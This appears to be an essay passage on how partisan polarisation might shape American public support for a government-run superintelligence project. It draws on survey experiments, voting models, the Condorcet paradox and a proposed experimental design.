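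The Week's *Is America's political divide just one big misunderstanding?* objects that people's private moderation matters less than what they do, and that Republicans kept supporting a president who didn't share that moderation. This is a serious objection, because elected leaders would probably make the decisions about a national AI project. Voters who didn't want a dominant AI might still keep in office a president who was building one.

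### Whether voters restrain their own party

The best evidence for that possibility comes from *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020). (Matthew Graham is not the Graham who collected the polls on atomic weapons.) In August and September 2018, 1,691 American voters chose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature, whose age, sex, party, policies and other features varied at random.

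In some contests, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor from his party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party. His opponent had a neutral entry instead, such as having served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule.

An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share from 50% to 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 points. The loss was only 3.5 points when the candidates had the combinations of party and policy that voters usually see in real elections.

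When the candidates came from different parties and both were neutral, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate was undemocratic, 54.8% still did. This drop of 8.3 points means the candidate lost roughly one in eight of the party's supporters who would otherwise have chosen them. Supporters of both parties were also harder on the other party's candidates than on their own.

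Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which voters care about both policy and democracy. With a single policy issue, a voter's payoff from a candidate is

payoff = −α(x − y)² − δM.

Here x is the policy the voter likes best and y is the candidate's policy. M is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 otherwise, α is the weight on policy and δ is the weight on democracy. Voters near the middle of the policy scale lose little by switching candidates, so they always choose the more democratic one. The stretch of the scale where this happens has a length of

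δ ÷ (α × distance between the candidates' policies).

Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, α is 1 and δ is 0.2. If the candidates stand at 0.4 and 0.6, the length is 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1, which covers every voter. If they stand at 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so only voters in the middle quarter always put democracy first. The length shrinks because most voters now give up far more on policy by choosing the other candidate, although nobody's commitment to democracy has changed.

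A real election gave a similar result. In 2017, a candidate for Montana's only U.S. House seat assaulted a journalist the day before the vote, when many people had already voted by absentee ballot. Graham and Svolik compared how absentee and election-day votes shifted in each precinct. Voters punished him by crossing party lines only in moderate precincts.

A president who wanted a dominant AI partly to keep his party in power might therefore lose few of his own voters. The experiment doesn't settle this, because its undemocratic positions were mostly small steps that a state politician might take. Some voters who overlook an unfair electoral map might still object to an attempt to hold power permanently.

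These results are compatible with Holliday's, since people can dislike what their party does and still vote for it to keep the other party out. Others may not mind what their party does. The Conversation's *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy* reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans support or are neutral towards at least one antidemocratic practice, and that only people who explicitly oppose such practices punish candidates for them.

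Graham and Svolik's results make it more plausible that a government could build a dominant AI without losing the next election. But they don't show that voters would ask for one, or approve it in a referendum where they could reject the project and still keep their party in office.

Party leaders might turn tolerance into support, as happened on other policies when experimenters told Republicans Trump's position. But the public doesn't always follow its leaders. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes a case in which American political leaders were united on an Israeli military response. In a Gallup poll, 65% of Republicans thought Israel's actions were justified, but only 31% of Democrats did.

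### Opponents at home and rivals abroad

Disliking the other party doesn't commit anyone to a view of China, and how bitterly the parties fight at home is a poor guide to what their supporters want abroad. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, ran two national survey experiments with Deborah Brooks and Stephen Brooks on what Americans think a typical Democrat or Republican wants in foreign policy. These stereotypes, or "partisan types", varied from issue to issue and were generally weaker and less distinct than in domestic politics. They also matched the parties' real foreign policy preferences fairly well.

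Politicians who fight over domestic policy also cooperate on some foreign policy. According to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, members of both parties in Congress often work together to challenge the president. They might do the same over a presidential AI project, even if each party would have liked to run it itself.

According to a popular theory, a foreign threat makes people at home put their differences aside. Rachel Myrick, who discusses her book on polarisation and foreign policy in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026), tested this on 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth read nothing, and the rest read a summary of real intelligence reports about China's military expansion, spying and ability to carry out cyber attacks. Some learned that the warnings came from nonpartisan experts, and others that they came from the Trump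 administration.

Democrats and Republicans who had read nothing differed in how threatening they found China. That gap was about a third as wide among people who read the warning from experts, and about twice as wide among people who read it from Trump. Neither warning clearly reduced affective polarisation, the difference between people's ratings of their own party's members and the other party's. It fell by one to three points out of 100, which could be chance.

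Other researchers ran a similar experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, and added a version in which the warning came from President Biden. This time, supporters of both parties became keener on assertive policies towards China, whoever gave the warning. Their dislike of the other party again didn't measurably fall. Trump's warning may have been less divisive than in 2019 because most people in both parties had since come to see China as a threat.

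The 2023 result counts against inferring attitudes to foreigners from party conflict. Support for being tough on China rose while feelings about the other party stayed much the same, so the two can change separately. However, neither experiment asked about a dominant AI, which is a much less familiar subject than trade or military spending.

### Individual opinions and national decisions

Even a reliable link between party hostility and a country's behaviour might mislead people about its citizens. The ecological fallacy is inferring what individuals are like from a fact about their group. Suppose two towns, Northfield and Southfield, each have 100 voters. The table shows how many of these voters want a national AI project.

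| | Strongly dislike the other party | Don't strongly dislike it | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 20 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 50 of 100 |
| Southfield | 2 of 20 | 28 of 80 | 30 of 100 |
| Both towns | 22 of 80 (28%) | 58 of 120 (48%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

In both towns, people who strongly dislike the other party are less likely than their neighbours to want a powerful AI. Northfield has more of these people, but support for the project is also higher there, which may be because the laboratory would bring jobs. The town totals alone could therefore wrongly suggest that partisan people want a powerful AI.

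The reverse inference, from individuals to the nation, can also fail. Suppose researchers knew exactly what every citizen wanted, and the country could have a national project, a project run jointly with allies, or no project:

- 35% prefer the national project, then the joint one, then none.
- 33% prefer the joint project, then none, then the national one.
- 32% prefer none, then the national project, then the joint one.

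In head-to-head votes, the national project beats the joint project with 67%, the joint project beats no project with 68%, and no project beats the national project with 65%. These majority preferences form a cycle of the kind the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

If the country votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result. If the first vote is between the joint project and no project, the final result is a national project. If it is between the national and joint projects, the result is no project, and if it is between the national project and no project, the result is a joint project. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind.

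Turnout can also reverse a majority. Suppose 600 of 1,000 adults oppose a national project and 400 support it. If half the opponents and 80% of the supporters vote, the project wins by 320 votes to 300. Strong partisans might be especially likely to vote, and the result would then reflect their views more than the country's.

Institutions also make some choices easier than others. A formal treaty for the United States to run AI jointly with other countries would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president might start a national project, perhaps in secret, with money Congress had already approved. A country whose voters slightly preferred the joint project could therefore end up with the national one.

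A president's choice of advisers may also matter. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues studied 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Aggressive decisions were more likely when hawkish advisers dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own leanings.

Officials may also be wrong about what the public wants. In seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, Kertzer and other colleagues compared the views of 4,852 foreign policy leaders with those of 13,687 members of the public. The leaders thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official who made the same mistake about AI might reject a joint project that voters would accept.

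### Whether distrust leads to a race or a refusal

Even if leaders, voters and the whole nation shared the same distrust, it wouldn't be clear how they would act on it. Each party might want to build a dominant AI before the other could, or both might refuse to build a system that the other would inherit after the next election.

Ruth, the invented nurse from Ohio, doesn't want the federal government to control superintelligence because she pictures the president she liked least in charge of it. Suppose a system under the party she prefers is worth 10 to her, one under the other party is worth −30, and having no system is worth 0. If each party is equally likely to end up in control, building it is worth

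0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10.

That is worse than 0, so Ruth would refuse if refusing meant that nobody would build it. But if she is sure the other party will otherwise build its own system and keep it, refusing is worth −30, and building now, at −10, is the better choice. Her distrust is the same in both cases, and only her belief about what happens after a refusal has changed.

Greater distrust of the other party would give Ruth a stronger reason for whichever choice she was already making. If a system under that party were worth −60 to her, building would be worth −25, which is still worse than having no system and still better than letting the other party build one.

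A voter on the other side could reason the same way, so both parties' supporters might race or both might refuse. They might also agree to a project that neither party could control alone, perhaps with a board on which each had a veto.

Existing evidence fits refusal somewhat better, at least for the party out of power. *The Group Theory of Parties* reports that people's trust in government when the other party controls it has fallen sharply since the 1970s. Pew found a similar pattern when it asked about confidence in the government to regulate AI, and the more doubtful party changed after Trump replaced Biden. But if the president's supporters become keener on an AI project as their opponents become warier, national support may hardly change. None of this shows what people would do if they thought the other party was about to build a system of its own.

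An experiment could test both predictions. *Finding the water’s edge* offers a model, because it describes experiments on support for military action, one of which varied the president's party. For AI, researchers would ask Democrats and Republicans whether to approve a national superintelligence project, and vary two facts at random:

- Control passes to whichever party wins each presidential election, or stays with a board on which both parties have a veto.
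- If Congress rejects the project, nobody builds a superintelligence, or the other party builds one when it next holds power.

If people fear that the other party will inherit the system, support should be lower when control passes with each election. If they want their own party to build one first, support should be higher when the other party would otherwise build its own. Both effects could appear, and their sizes would show which was stronger. A survey of about 3,100 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point effect of either fact when opinion is evenly divided.

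The researchers would also need to measure beforehand how much each person dislikes the other party. If the effects were no larger among people with strong dislike, party hostility would be unlikely to explain the effects.

### Countries with other party systems

Findings about the United States may not apply even to other democracies. According to *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* (2025), earlier studies found a large rise in American affective polarisation that no other democracy had matched.

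In countries with several large parties, parties often have to govern in coalition. A party that expects to share power can't count on controlling a dominant AI alone, and a junior partner might support the government only if it stops the AI project. Voters may also loathe one party but feel comfortable with several others, so their fear of the next government would depend on which parties joined it.

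But a country with many parties can still have a two-sided conflict. Brazil has many parties, and the voters known as *antipetistas* share a dislike of one of them, the Workers' Party (PT). They might think about a state-run AI much as Ruth does, with the PT in place of the president she liked least.

In a one-party state such as China, no rival party can inherit the system, so Ruth's reason for refusing largely disappears. Factions within the ruling party may still fear each other, but outsiders can't easily observe their conflict, and surveys of the public may not help if people are careful about what they say.

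Suspicion of other countries doesn't seem to need party competition. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran a survey experiment in China and the United States on the security dilemma, in which one country sees another's defensive measures as threats. They found evidence of this thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Considering the other country's point of view changed people's policy preferences, often towards escalation rather than cooperation.
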